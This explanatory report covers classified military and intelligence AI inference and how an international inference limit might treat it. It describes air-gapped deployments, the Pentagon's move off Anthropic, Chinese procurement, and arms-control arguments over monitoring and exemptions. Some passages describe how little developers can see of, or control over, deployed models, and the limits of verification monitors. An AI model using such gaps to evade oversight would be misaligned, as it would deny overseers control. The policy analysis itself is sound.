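# Military, intelligence and classified AI inference under an international limit

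## What classified inference is and what a limit would ask of it

Classified inference means running trained AI models on computer networks that a government reserves for secret information. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, from the US Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense), gives the purposes of classified inference as combining data, understanding a situation and supporting decisions in combat. Other governments also keep secret networks, and none is likely to open them to foreign inspectors.

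An international limit on inference, one idea in AI governance, would cap how much inference a state may run, the chips available for it, or the uses it may serve. No such limit exists, so any account of how one would work has to rely on proposals, experiments and the record of older treaties. There are broadly three positions on what a limit should do about military and intelligence systems: leave them out, cover them under special inspection rules, or give up on limiting them and settle for voluntary confidence-building measures, such as notices and hotlines.

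### Training and inference

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. Inference comes after training. The weights stay fixed while chips compute a reply to a user's prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

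Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do both. By a common rule of thumb, a model with N parameters (the individual weights) needs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it handles at inference and about 6N for each token of training data, because training also works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A large training run links thousands of chips for weeks or months, while separate inference jobs can run on small groups of chips, with no data passing between the groups. But an owner can switch a large cluster from training to inference by loading different software. Counting the chips in a data center therefore shows how much of either kind of work they could do, but not which kind they have done.

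Governments have so far aimed their rules at training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and an American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared these two regimes with Britain's emerging code of practice and found no obligation on inference in any of them. The comparison covers only Western regimes, and none is an arms control agreement, but other writers on computing thresholds usually start from these rules.

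Inference matters as well as training because a finished model can still become more capable. Its operator can let it reason for longer, sample many answers and keep the best, or run it in a loop with tools and a memory. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 when the operator uses repeated sampling or longer reasoning. If these figures are even roughly right, a state that agreed to stop training larger models could still get more out of the models and chips it already had.

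### How a model runs behind an air gap

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to any less secure network. Sites within the network can still connect to each other, so a classified network can link bases in several countries and count as air-gapped. Engineers also use the term more loosely for networks that accept files through a guarded transfer point between security levels (a "cross-domain" process).

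An ordinary chatbot user sends a prompt to a company's data centre and gets a reply. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) warn in *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, that the cloud provider can then see everything its clients ask, which for a military client is already a leak. An air-gapped system instead runs the model where the data is kept.

So someone has to carry the weights into the closed system. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a Vox account of one delivery, in which a representative of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, arrived with armed security at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, with the weights in locked metal briefcases. Most deliveries are presumably more routine. *Uploading Model Repositories for an air-gapped environment*, a page of Cloudera's product documentation, describes a procedure in which administrators transfer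 the model files by hand and load them into the system's own storage.

Everything else the model needs must be inside as well. TrueFoundry, a company that sells such installations, lists graphics processors to run the models, databases, copies of software packages, monitoring tools and a local registry that accepts only signed models. The signature lets the receiving side check that nobody has altered the file. The chips therefore sit inside the protected enclosure, and people with access to that network send their prompts from inside it.

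Before that, the government tests the model. The fullest public description of this testing comes from a lawsuit in which the AI company Anthropic challenged a federal ban on its products. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud companies and the Department of War run security tests and evaluations on each new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, before anyone may use it in operations. The evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

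Updates to air-gapped models arrive slowly. On a commercial cloud, an engineer can change the model by changing a setting. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), the same change behind an air gap requires moving a signed bundle of files, repeating the security review and logging everyone who had custody of the files. The firm TrueFoundry says updates usually arrive monthly to quarterly, on physical media. Both sources describe commercial practice, and a secret programme may well be stricter or slower. According to the court record, Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model that completely replaces it.

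Precision Federal's *On-prem LLM deployment for air-gapped federal environments* (2026), a contractor's guide, describes systems with no link to the vendor's servers, no automatic updates and no outbound telemetry, the usage data that software normally sends back to its maker. Without telemetry, the vendor cannot monitor customers' use as it usually would. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, has a reduced safeguard that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. Nobody in the case disputed that Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Anthropic's usage policy binds the department only by contract.

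Air gaps matter a good deal for an inference limit because any logs stay with the state whose compliance is in question. By contrast, a regulator who wants to know how people use a commercial model can ask the company for its logs.

Some vendors can see more of how their models are used in classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud, uses safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and involves security-cleared OpenAI engineers and researchers. OpenAI claims that this lets it verify independently that the department respects the contract's prohibitions, but this is the company's interpretation of its own contract. Even if the claim is correct, the knowledge is held by cleared staff, who could not lawfully give classified details to a foreign inspector.

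### Classification tiers

The United States sorts sensitive information into three main levels, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. The Pentagon rates cloud computing systems on a separate scale of Impact Levels, which falls under the Defense Information Systems Agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover only unclassified information, including "controlled unclassified" information, which is sensitive but not secret. So Claude's approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025 did not extend to secret data.

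Classified work begins at Impact Level 6, which covers storing and processing information up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). The next level is Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The US Department of War plans to deploy commercial models at both levels.

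Fewer people know what is on the higher tiers. Only named individuals have access to the most sensitive programmes, so even officials with top secret clearance may not know that a given programme exists. A government that promised to report all its AI chips would first have to give someone inside it the access needed to compile the list.

### Who owns the hardware

Some classified inference runs on machines that the government owns. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Each chip joins a general processor to an accelerator of the same generation as Nvidia's H100, which governance proposals often use as a unit of account, so Venado is roughly 2,560 "H100-equivalents". A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, would require states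 to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Venado spent its first year on open science before the laboratory moved it to a classified network, where it now runs OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at three weapons laboratories. Outsiders know its size because it began in the open, and they might never have learned it if the machine had been classified from the start. Venado also does other scientific work, so its chip count overstates the inference it performs.

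In a second arrangement, a commercial cloud company owns the data centres and sets aside a region (the industry's term for a group of data centres) for classified customers. The cloud company knows how many chips it has installed and how much power they draw, and the agency knows what its staff ask. The model's developer, if it is a different firm, may know neither. One advantage for a limit is that a private company holds records of the hardware, but secrecy rules still bind that company.

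A vehicle, ship or aircraft may carry a few chips and a compact model, which engineers call deployment at the "edge". OpenAI excludes edge devices from its agreement, saying they could power autonomous lethal weapons. Ansari notes that developers can now compress capabilities that used to need a data centre into small models that run on consumer hardware. A system this small could fall below a threshold like the draft treaty's 16 H100-equivalents, and because it moves, it has no fixed site to list.

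### What a limit would count, and what a secret site would have to reveal

Arms control agreements commonly rely on declarations, in which each state reports what it holds to the other parties or an international body. For AI, states would declare chips, sites or workloads. In an inspection, outsiders visit a site and compare what they find with the declaration. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". In practice, verification is wider than inspecting declared sites, because it has to establish that the declared figures are true and that no undeclared site exists.

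The Board sketches one reporting system for large training runs, in which developers notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power confirm the notice before granting access. The check works because the developer and the company renting out the computing power are separate parties that keep their own records. At a government-owned site, the state would both file and confirm the notice.

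How much a secret site would have to give away depends on what the limit counts.

**A cap on chips** would require a site to reveal that it exists, where it is, and how many chips of each type it holds, but not its models, prompts or users. This is the least intrusive option, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists chip numbers, energy consumption and location among the things a system could verify. The Board also warns that basic facts such as location or computing capacity may leak other strategic secrets, and some programmes keep even the existence of a site secret. A cap also doesn't distinguish idle chips from busy ones, or chips that simulate warheads from chips that answer prompts.

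**A budget of computation or tokens** counts work done over a period, so a site would have to reveal running totals from a meter or log that other states trusted. If the budget were in tokens, an inspector would also need to know the size of the model, because larger models need more operations per token. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak of an H100, can produce at most 5,000 tokens a second with a model of 100 billion parameters, which needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. With a model of 10 billion parameters, the maximum is 50,000. Real systems fall well short of both figures, but an inspector who knew only the chip and its running time could be wrong about the number of tokens by a factor of ten. A budget in operations avoids disclosing the model's size. Either unit still produces a record over time, and a jump in use in the week before a military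 operation would interest an adversary. Reporting totals by the quarter or the year would make such jumps harder to see, but it would also delay the discovery of a breach.

**A ban on certain uses**, such as choosing targets without human approval, would restrict the purpose of inference but not its amount. To show that it complied, a site would have to reveal something about its prompts and outputs, or about the software that connects the model to weapons and databases. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists "application-specific verification", but its example is checking whether a system serves a particular sector, such as healthcare, finance or the military. Telling target selection apart from supply planning inside one military network requires a much finer distinction. Anthropic's contract terms with the Pentagon contained two bans of this kind, on mass surveillance of Americans and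 on lethal autonomous warfare. Although Anthropic had built the model and written the terms, it could not directly see whether the Pentagon kept to them, and a rival state would start with less information.

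## What is known about AI on classified networks

Most public knowledge of classified inference concerns the United States, where companies advertise their defence contracts and a lawsuit made some of the working arrangements public. The evidence on China comes mainly from purchase notices and research papers. European governments have published little beyond contract announcements. It is easier everywhere to learn which firms a government has signed with than how its staff use the models.

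### The first American deployments

In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. A Microsoft executive told Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, that no major language model had previously run fully cut off from the internet. The project took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the system. The model could read the files users gave it, but Microsoft kept its weights fixed, so no secrets could end up in them. Microsoft's announcement is good evidence that the model was installed but weak evidence that analysts relied on it, because the agencies still had to test and accredit the service.

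*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) traces Claude's presence on classified networks to a 2024 deal between Anthropic, the data analysis company Palantir, and Amazon Web Services. Between them, Palantir and Amazon ran the secure software platforms and the cloud that hosted the model. Claude also became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. In its complaint against the government, Anthropic said Claude was "reportedly" the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. It may have used that qualifier because it could not see what else was running there. Anthropic's statement need not conflict with the claim about Microsoft's model, which served the intelligence agencies.

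German also describes retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model answer questions about secret files it was never trained on. When an analyst types a question, the system searches a library that holds only documents the analyst has clearance to read. It passes the question and the relevant passages to the model, which writes a reply. An analyst who works on Iraq cannot extract secrets about China this way, because neither the library nor the model contains them.

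Operators often set AI systems on classified networks to erase the questions and answers when a session ends. This is sensible for security, but it complicates an inference limit. If a treaty set a budget in tokens, the site would need to install a meter before the counting period began, and the meter would have to keep its totals after the conversations were erased.

### The "AI-first" memo and the agreements of May 2026

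On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a six-page memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. He set up seven lead projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is to give three million civilian and military staff, at all classification levels, access to leading models. A classified annex contains further projects.

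Several of Hegseth's orders bear directly on what a limit would have to deal with:

- Vendors must be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and the department will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys.
- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must include standard "any lawful use" language.
- The department will expand its access to computing power "from datacenters to the edge", drawing on private investment, and will help to set technical standards for new secure data centres.
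- Its Chief Digital and AI Office must create metrics of how much staff use each AI system, and the department will steer money by them.

If the office carried out the last of these orders, the Pentagon now has usage figures. They would be the natural starting point for a declaration, though nothing in the memo suggests that Hegseth meant to share them with other countries. Vendors describe monthly to quarterly updates for air-gapped systems, and the 30-day target is about as fast as the quickest of these. If the department meets it, a declared list of models could be out of date within weeks.

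The agreements followed on 1 May. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, eight companies will provide resources to deploy their capabilities on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early reports, such as Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, listed seven companies, without Oracle.

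The Pentagon's eight AI agreements do not each put a model into service. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* points out that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply the computing on which models run, and that Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed. Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which are open, so the military can inspect and modify them. A government can also copy an open model to any number of machines without telling the developer. Federal News Network noted at the time that it was unclear how the Pentagon would use the new tools.

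Deployment has probably become faster. Newer AI firms told Reuters, in a report carried by Republic World, that the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in under three months, down from 18 months or longer.

According to the department's announcement, more than 1.3 million staff used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, in its first five months and generated tens of millions of prompts. These figures are not evidence about the volume of classified inference, because GenAI.mil handled only unclassified work when German described it in April. The department added ChatGPT to its approved tools at the end of August, also for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A Pentagon official told German that the department wanted AI tools at every classification level but would not give a timeline.

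### The move off Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the American military used Claude in that war. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March Cameron Stanley, head of the Pentagon's AI office, expected that even starting to replace Claude there would take over a month.

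Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, that the work on Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not explain whether the 90% referred to systems, users or computation. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, faster than both. His remarks are about the best public evidence of which models are now used for classified work.

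On 5 October the department announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", a statement it also gave to MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites several people familiar with the matter who said staff had used Claude until the week before, in intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran. Multiple sources said it was used inside Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's "months ago". Perhaps he and the sources meant different parts of Maven, or perhaps one account is wrong. The department had already declined to discuss the details of the transition with Scientific American.

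Michael's latest statement adds a little more uncertainty. On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as replying "Not for sort of war activities" and not for the things that Anthropic refuses to do. This is narrower than the flat statement of October. He may have been speaking loosely on television, or the Pentagon may still be using Claude for some purposes.

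A senior official and people who worked with the system disagreed in public about which model one well-known platform was running, and outsiders could not settle the question, even though the platform belonged to an open society with a free press and a lawsuit was in progress. The military replaced one company's weights with another's, which it could have done on the same chips. Monitoring a cap on chips would therefore not have revealed the switch, but enforcing a treaty that listed approved models would have required detecting it.

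### What the vendors can see and what they have published

The litigation also clarified how much a model's developer can do after delivery. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a court statement by an Anthropic executive named Ramasamy, who said that Anthropic could supply updates only with the approval of both the government and its cloud provider. The government later abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model once it was in place. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington nonetheless upheld one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates. Such a developer can shape the model before delivery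 but cannot read the prompts afterward, so it could not tell an inspector how the model is being used.

OpenAI's contract terms are the best known of any vendor's because it published some of them. Its classified service runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software and cleared staff involved. Under the published terms, OpenAI keeps full discretion over the safety software, including classifiers (automatic filters for prohibited use), and can terminate the contract if the department breaks the terms. The department also affirmed in those terms that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement.

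The clause on weapons is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. The company lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. The clause forbids the system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. No court has tested that reading. The department did not explain in May whether these terms carry over into the new agreement, and mentioned only "lawful operational use" in its announcement.

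The contract also does not reliably show where OpenAI's models run. It excludes intelligence agencies, but Microsoft had installed a model based on GPT-4 for them two years earlier. The excerpts OpenAI published are about permitted use and do not give the number of chips, sites, users or tokens.

### The plan to train on classified data

Until 2026, all public accounts described models that processed secret documents but were not trained on them. The Pentagon has since discussed letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, a defence official told MIT Technology Review. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, staff would bring a copy of a company's model and the secret data together in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see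 it only in rare cases and with clearance. The department would first run a trial on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The official did not claim that training on secret data had started.

Intelligence officers worry that a model that has learned from secret reports may repeat them to people without clearance. Microsoft avoided this risk by keeping GPT-4 static. A former CIA analyst told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". The department could avoid this problem by training a separate version for each group of users, but it would then have more models to maintain.

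The plan matters for an inference limit because a classified site could be used for training as well as inference. Adapting an existing model usually takes far less computation than training one from scratch, so a site could do it between its ordinary duties on the chips it already has, without new buildings or power lines. Outsiders can test the commercial version of Claude or ChatGPT and guess at what the classified copy can do, but a model trained on years of intelligence reports would have no public counterpart to test.

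### China

Chinese military use of language models is harder to document, partly because the models are easier to get. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, publishes the weights of its main models, and Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. A unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can download one and run it on its own machines without signing a contract with the developer or informing it.

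The firmest evidence concerns hospitals. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command had authorised the use of a DeepSeek model to suggest treatment plans to doctors, with all data staying on local servers. This shows that the PLA runs a large model on its own hardware, but not whether it uses one on classified networks or in combat.

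Procurement records reveal more about military work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. The suppliers included many civilian firms and universities as well as state-owned arms makers. The data stop just before DeepSeek's breakthrough model of January 2025 and cover all kinds of AI, not only language models.

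Two later counts cover DeepSeek itself, and they differ widely. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its affiliated defence industry. Reuters could not verify the figure. That October Reuters published its own review of research papers, patents and tenders. It had seen a dozen tenders from PLA bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. The official counted the wider defence industry and may have had access to more records, which could explain much of the gap. The American government also had a motive to stress the company's military ties while it was considering restrictions on Chinese AI.

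Research papers show what Chinese military scientists are trying to build. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. The researchers did not say whether it had been put into service. Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, judged in *Artificial Eyes* (2025) that the PLA had probably already bought generative AI for intelligence work, but the company had not observed a working system.

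These records can both overstate and understate what the PLA uses. A tender proves that a unit wanted a product and an award proves that it paid for one, but neither proves that the product works or that anyone uses it, and contractors have an incentive to exaggerate. The most sensitive purchases never appear in public notices. It seems safe to conclude that parts of the PLA run large language models on their own machines and want them for intelligence and command. It is reasonable to infer from how militaries behave that they do so on top-secret networks, but there is little direct evidence of this. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and China has no known equivalent of the Pentagon's announcement of May 2026.

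### Britain, France and NATO

Some of America's allies have bought the same kind of infrastructure. In September 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence and Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract for a sovereign cloud, using a version of Google's system that runs without an internet connection. NATO's Communications and Information Agency signed a smaller deal for the same product that November, for a training and analysis centre in Poland. Google offers its Gemini models on this system, so both customers could run a large model on an air-gapped network, but the announcements do not establish that either does.

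In 2025 a NATO agency bought a version of Palantir's Maven system for the alliance's operational command, which announced that it would use large language models among other tools. The public does not know which models these are. A limit on states would be hard to apply here because the same inference might be attributed to the alliance headquarters, the American contractor or the 32 member governments.

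France has been the most open about hardware. Its armed forces ministry publicised Asgard, a classified supercomputer for military AI at Suresnes, outside Paris. In January 2026 it announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral to use the company's models on infrastructure under French control. A government may therefore disclose the existence and location of a secret site when it wants to impress allies or rivals, but letting them count the chips inside would go further.

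### What remains unpublished

No government has published how many chips it uses for classified inference. Outsiders know the size of individual machines, such as Venado at Los Alamos, but Venado belongs to the Department of Energy rather than the Pentagon. Outside estimates of chip production and sales might narrow the range for a country's total number of chips, but they would not show which chips went to secret programmes.

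The volume of inference is equally unclear. User counts would not reveal it, as a rough calculation with GenAI.mil's unclassified figures shows. If "tens of millions" means 50 million prompts over five months, each prompt involves 2,000 tokens in total, and the model has 100 billion parameters, the work comes to about 2 × 10^22 operations. A chip as fast as an H100, running at a tenth of its peak speed, would need about 2,300 days, so about 15 such chips could have done the work in the five months if it had arrived evenly. That is just under the 16 H100-equivalents at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require a declaration.

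The true figure is surely higher, because staff work in the daytime and the department also reports hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, each of which may call the model many times per task. Nobody outside the department knows whether agents multiply the total by two or by a thousand. For classified networks, even the number of prompts is not public.

No government publishes a list of the sites where classified AI runs. The American announcements name networks and security levels, which may span many buildings, and the companies do not disclose which data centres serve them. Hegseth's classified annex presumably describes some programmes that have no public name. A Chinese purchase notice may name the buying unit, but the chips may be somewhere other than that unit's address.

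## The case for leaving military and intelligence systems out

Governments keep secret how many chips they use for classified AI and where those chips are. An inference limit would require them to declare much of this unless it exempted military and intelligence systems. With that exemption, the limit would apply only to companies and civilian agencies, and inspectors would never ask to enter a classified site.

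Much of the best reasoning for an exemption comes from arms control scholars who do not propose one. They explain why a government that intends to comply with an agreement may still refuse to let others verify its compliance.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to stop arms races, which are expensive for everyone, when a deal should suit both sides. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. A state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect wherever it liked, but states rarely do this because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it and what else is there.

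In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter the first state from cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the second state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating is more than the maximum the first state can safely allow, no deal will hold, even though both states would be better off with one.

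The minimum depends on how quickly cheating pays off. Suppose that in each period a cheating state pays a cost *k* and succeeds in arming with probability *λ*. If it fails, the monitors catch it with probability *τ*. Success also becomes known, so the cheating comes to light with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). Let *G* be the state's gain from arming and *S* the most that its rival can offer it for complying. Leaving out a discount for delay, the state complies if

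[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

With the invented figures *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, monitors have to catch at least a third of failed attempts if arming succeeds one time in ten, and at least seven in eight if it succeeds one time in five. Operators can switch a cluster to different work by loading new software, so cheating on an inference limit could succeed quickly, and the monitoring would have to be strict.

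In Coe and Vaynman's historical cases, leaders worried about what inspectors would learn. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that guarded him, while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman claim that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the 2003 war, if inspections had not put the regime at risk. Nobody can test that claim, but the recordings are good evidence that the fear was real.

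The Iraqi case also supports an exemption. If a treaty covered secret AI sites, a state might turn inspectors away to protect its intelligence work, and its rivals might conclude that it was cheating. If those sites were exempt, turning inspectors away would not breach the treaty, so it would not be evidence of cheating.

The conflict between proving compliance and keeping secrets is worst when permitted and forbidden activities share a site. According to Coe and Vaynman, it also gets worse when the limited item is small, quick to deploy or similar to civilian equipment, when the military owns the site, and when the state is generally secretive. Most of these conditions apply to classified inference. The same chips can run a permitted model and a forbidden one, often in a building that holds other secrets.

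In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how two features affected past negotiations over 24 weapon technologies. They measured "distinguishability", how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and "integration", how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration matters because inspectors of a widely used technology also learn about other activities around it. Almost every attempt at an agreement failed in what they call the "dead zone", technologies that were both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as drones, cyber weapons and post-1970 satellites.

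American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted to include the American space shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections to determine a spacecraft's purpose could disclose too much. Nuclear plants are also hard to classify by purpose, but they are separate from most other military activity, so states could tolerate inspectors there.

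Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because only access to a system's inner workings would reveal its purpose. This is a forecast, since AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied and they deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. It fits a ban on certain uses, which would require the access they describe, better than a cap on chips, which would require only a count.

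### What a secret site's reports would tell a rival

A site's reports to an international body could reveal a lot even if they included no prompts. The examples below are reasoning about what an analyst could infer, not known cases of spying.

- **Chip counts** would show which agency or military command gets the most computing power, and repeated counts would show where a government is spending more. New chips at a site that handles intercepted messages would suggest plans to read more of them. Low counts are revealing too. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and other countries did not know it.
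- **Load over time** would show a site's normal rhythm and any break in it. If a site served analysts of one region, a jump in its use would suggest a crisis or an operation there. A site that ran near its maximum all year would have little in reserve for a war.
- **Outages** would show how fragile the system is. If one site failed and the load at another rose, an observer could guess which was the backup. The length of the outage would show how quickly staff could repair the damage, which would help anyone planning sabotage.

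Quarterly totals would hide most changes in load, but they would also delay the discovery of breaches. If a site's use rose by 30% for one week before an attack, a daily report would show the jump immediately, while the quarterly total would rise by only about 2%, which ordinary growth could hide.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that even narrow reports become more revealing when a rival combines them with satellite images and data on power consumption, hiring and supply chains. Rivals can also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A government therefore can't be sure, when it signs, how much its reports will reveal.

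### How the problems feed each other

Daley, a Canadian professor, published his argument in August 2026. His example is a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set size and allow monitoring of it. He argues that the obstacles to such a deal make each other worse:

1. A state fears that monitors will spy on it, so it restricts what they can see.
2. The restrictions leave its rival unsure whether it is complying.
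3. Officials in the rival state, some of whom may oppose any deal, point to the doubt and demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, and the first state's fear of spying grows.

Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools for checking an agreement can also make espionage more effective. Daley applies this to AI, which could help monitors find a forbidden training run but also help them extract secrets from the data they collect. He adds that no monitoring tool can settle how much doubt is acceptable, because that is a political decision, and opponents of a deal can always describe another way to cheat.

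Although Daley writes about training, the cycle would probably be harder to escape with inference. Monitoring of a training run can stop when the run ends, but classified inference supports intelligence and military work every day, so monitors would be permanently close to that work.

Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability". Engineers would design the monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, so inspectors would not have to promise to ignore secrets they came across. The inspected state could verify what the monitors had collected, kept and disclosed. For an inference budget, a sealed meter might report only that a site had stayed under its cap that quarter. A technical body would specify what each device could reveal to a capable adversary and test how much leaks when someone queries the device repeatedly or combines its answers with other data.

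Daley admits that it "remains conjecture" whether this can work against a state. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says this research does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a determined government. He expects filterability to slow the cycle without ending it.

Supporters of an exemption can fairly reply that no government should admit monitors to its most secret sites based on a conjecture. Daley, however, concludes that laboratories, chip makers and governments should start joint tests before treaty positions become fixed. If those tests went well, this part of the case for an exemption would weaken.

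### Exemptions in existing AI law

The EU has already left military and intelligence systems out of its AI law. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

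The Act's preamble gives reasons for the exclusion, including that the EU's founding treaty reserves national security to the member states and that defence policy is subject to public international law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). Neither is a good argument for exempting armed forces from an international limit, because states would make that limit themselves, by treaty, and it would be part of international law.

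Article 3 of the AI convention of the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, makes separate exemptions for national security, national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. A state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions. A state may therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies. The defence exemption is absolute: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

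In a document on EU Monitor, the EU describes the AI Act as its main means of implementing the convention and notes that both exclude national security. A European government can therefore keep a classified model outside both.

The American government objects to international controls more broadly. In November 2026 VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that President Trump had declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's term for AI. A military exemption alone would therefore probably not win his agreement to a limit.

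These laws and statements are good evidence of what governments want, but weaker evidence of what they would accept in an arms control negotiation. The European laws deal with safety and human rights and do not cap inference. Leaving the armed forces out of a law on consumer products or discrimination is fairly easy, but leaving them out of an agreement meant to reduce a military danger may remove most of the agreement's value.

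### Who decides, and what a state could relabel

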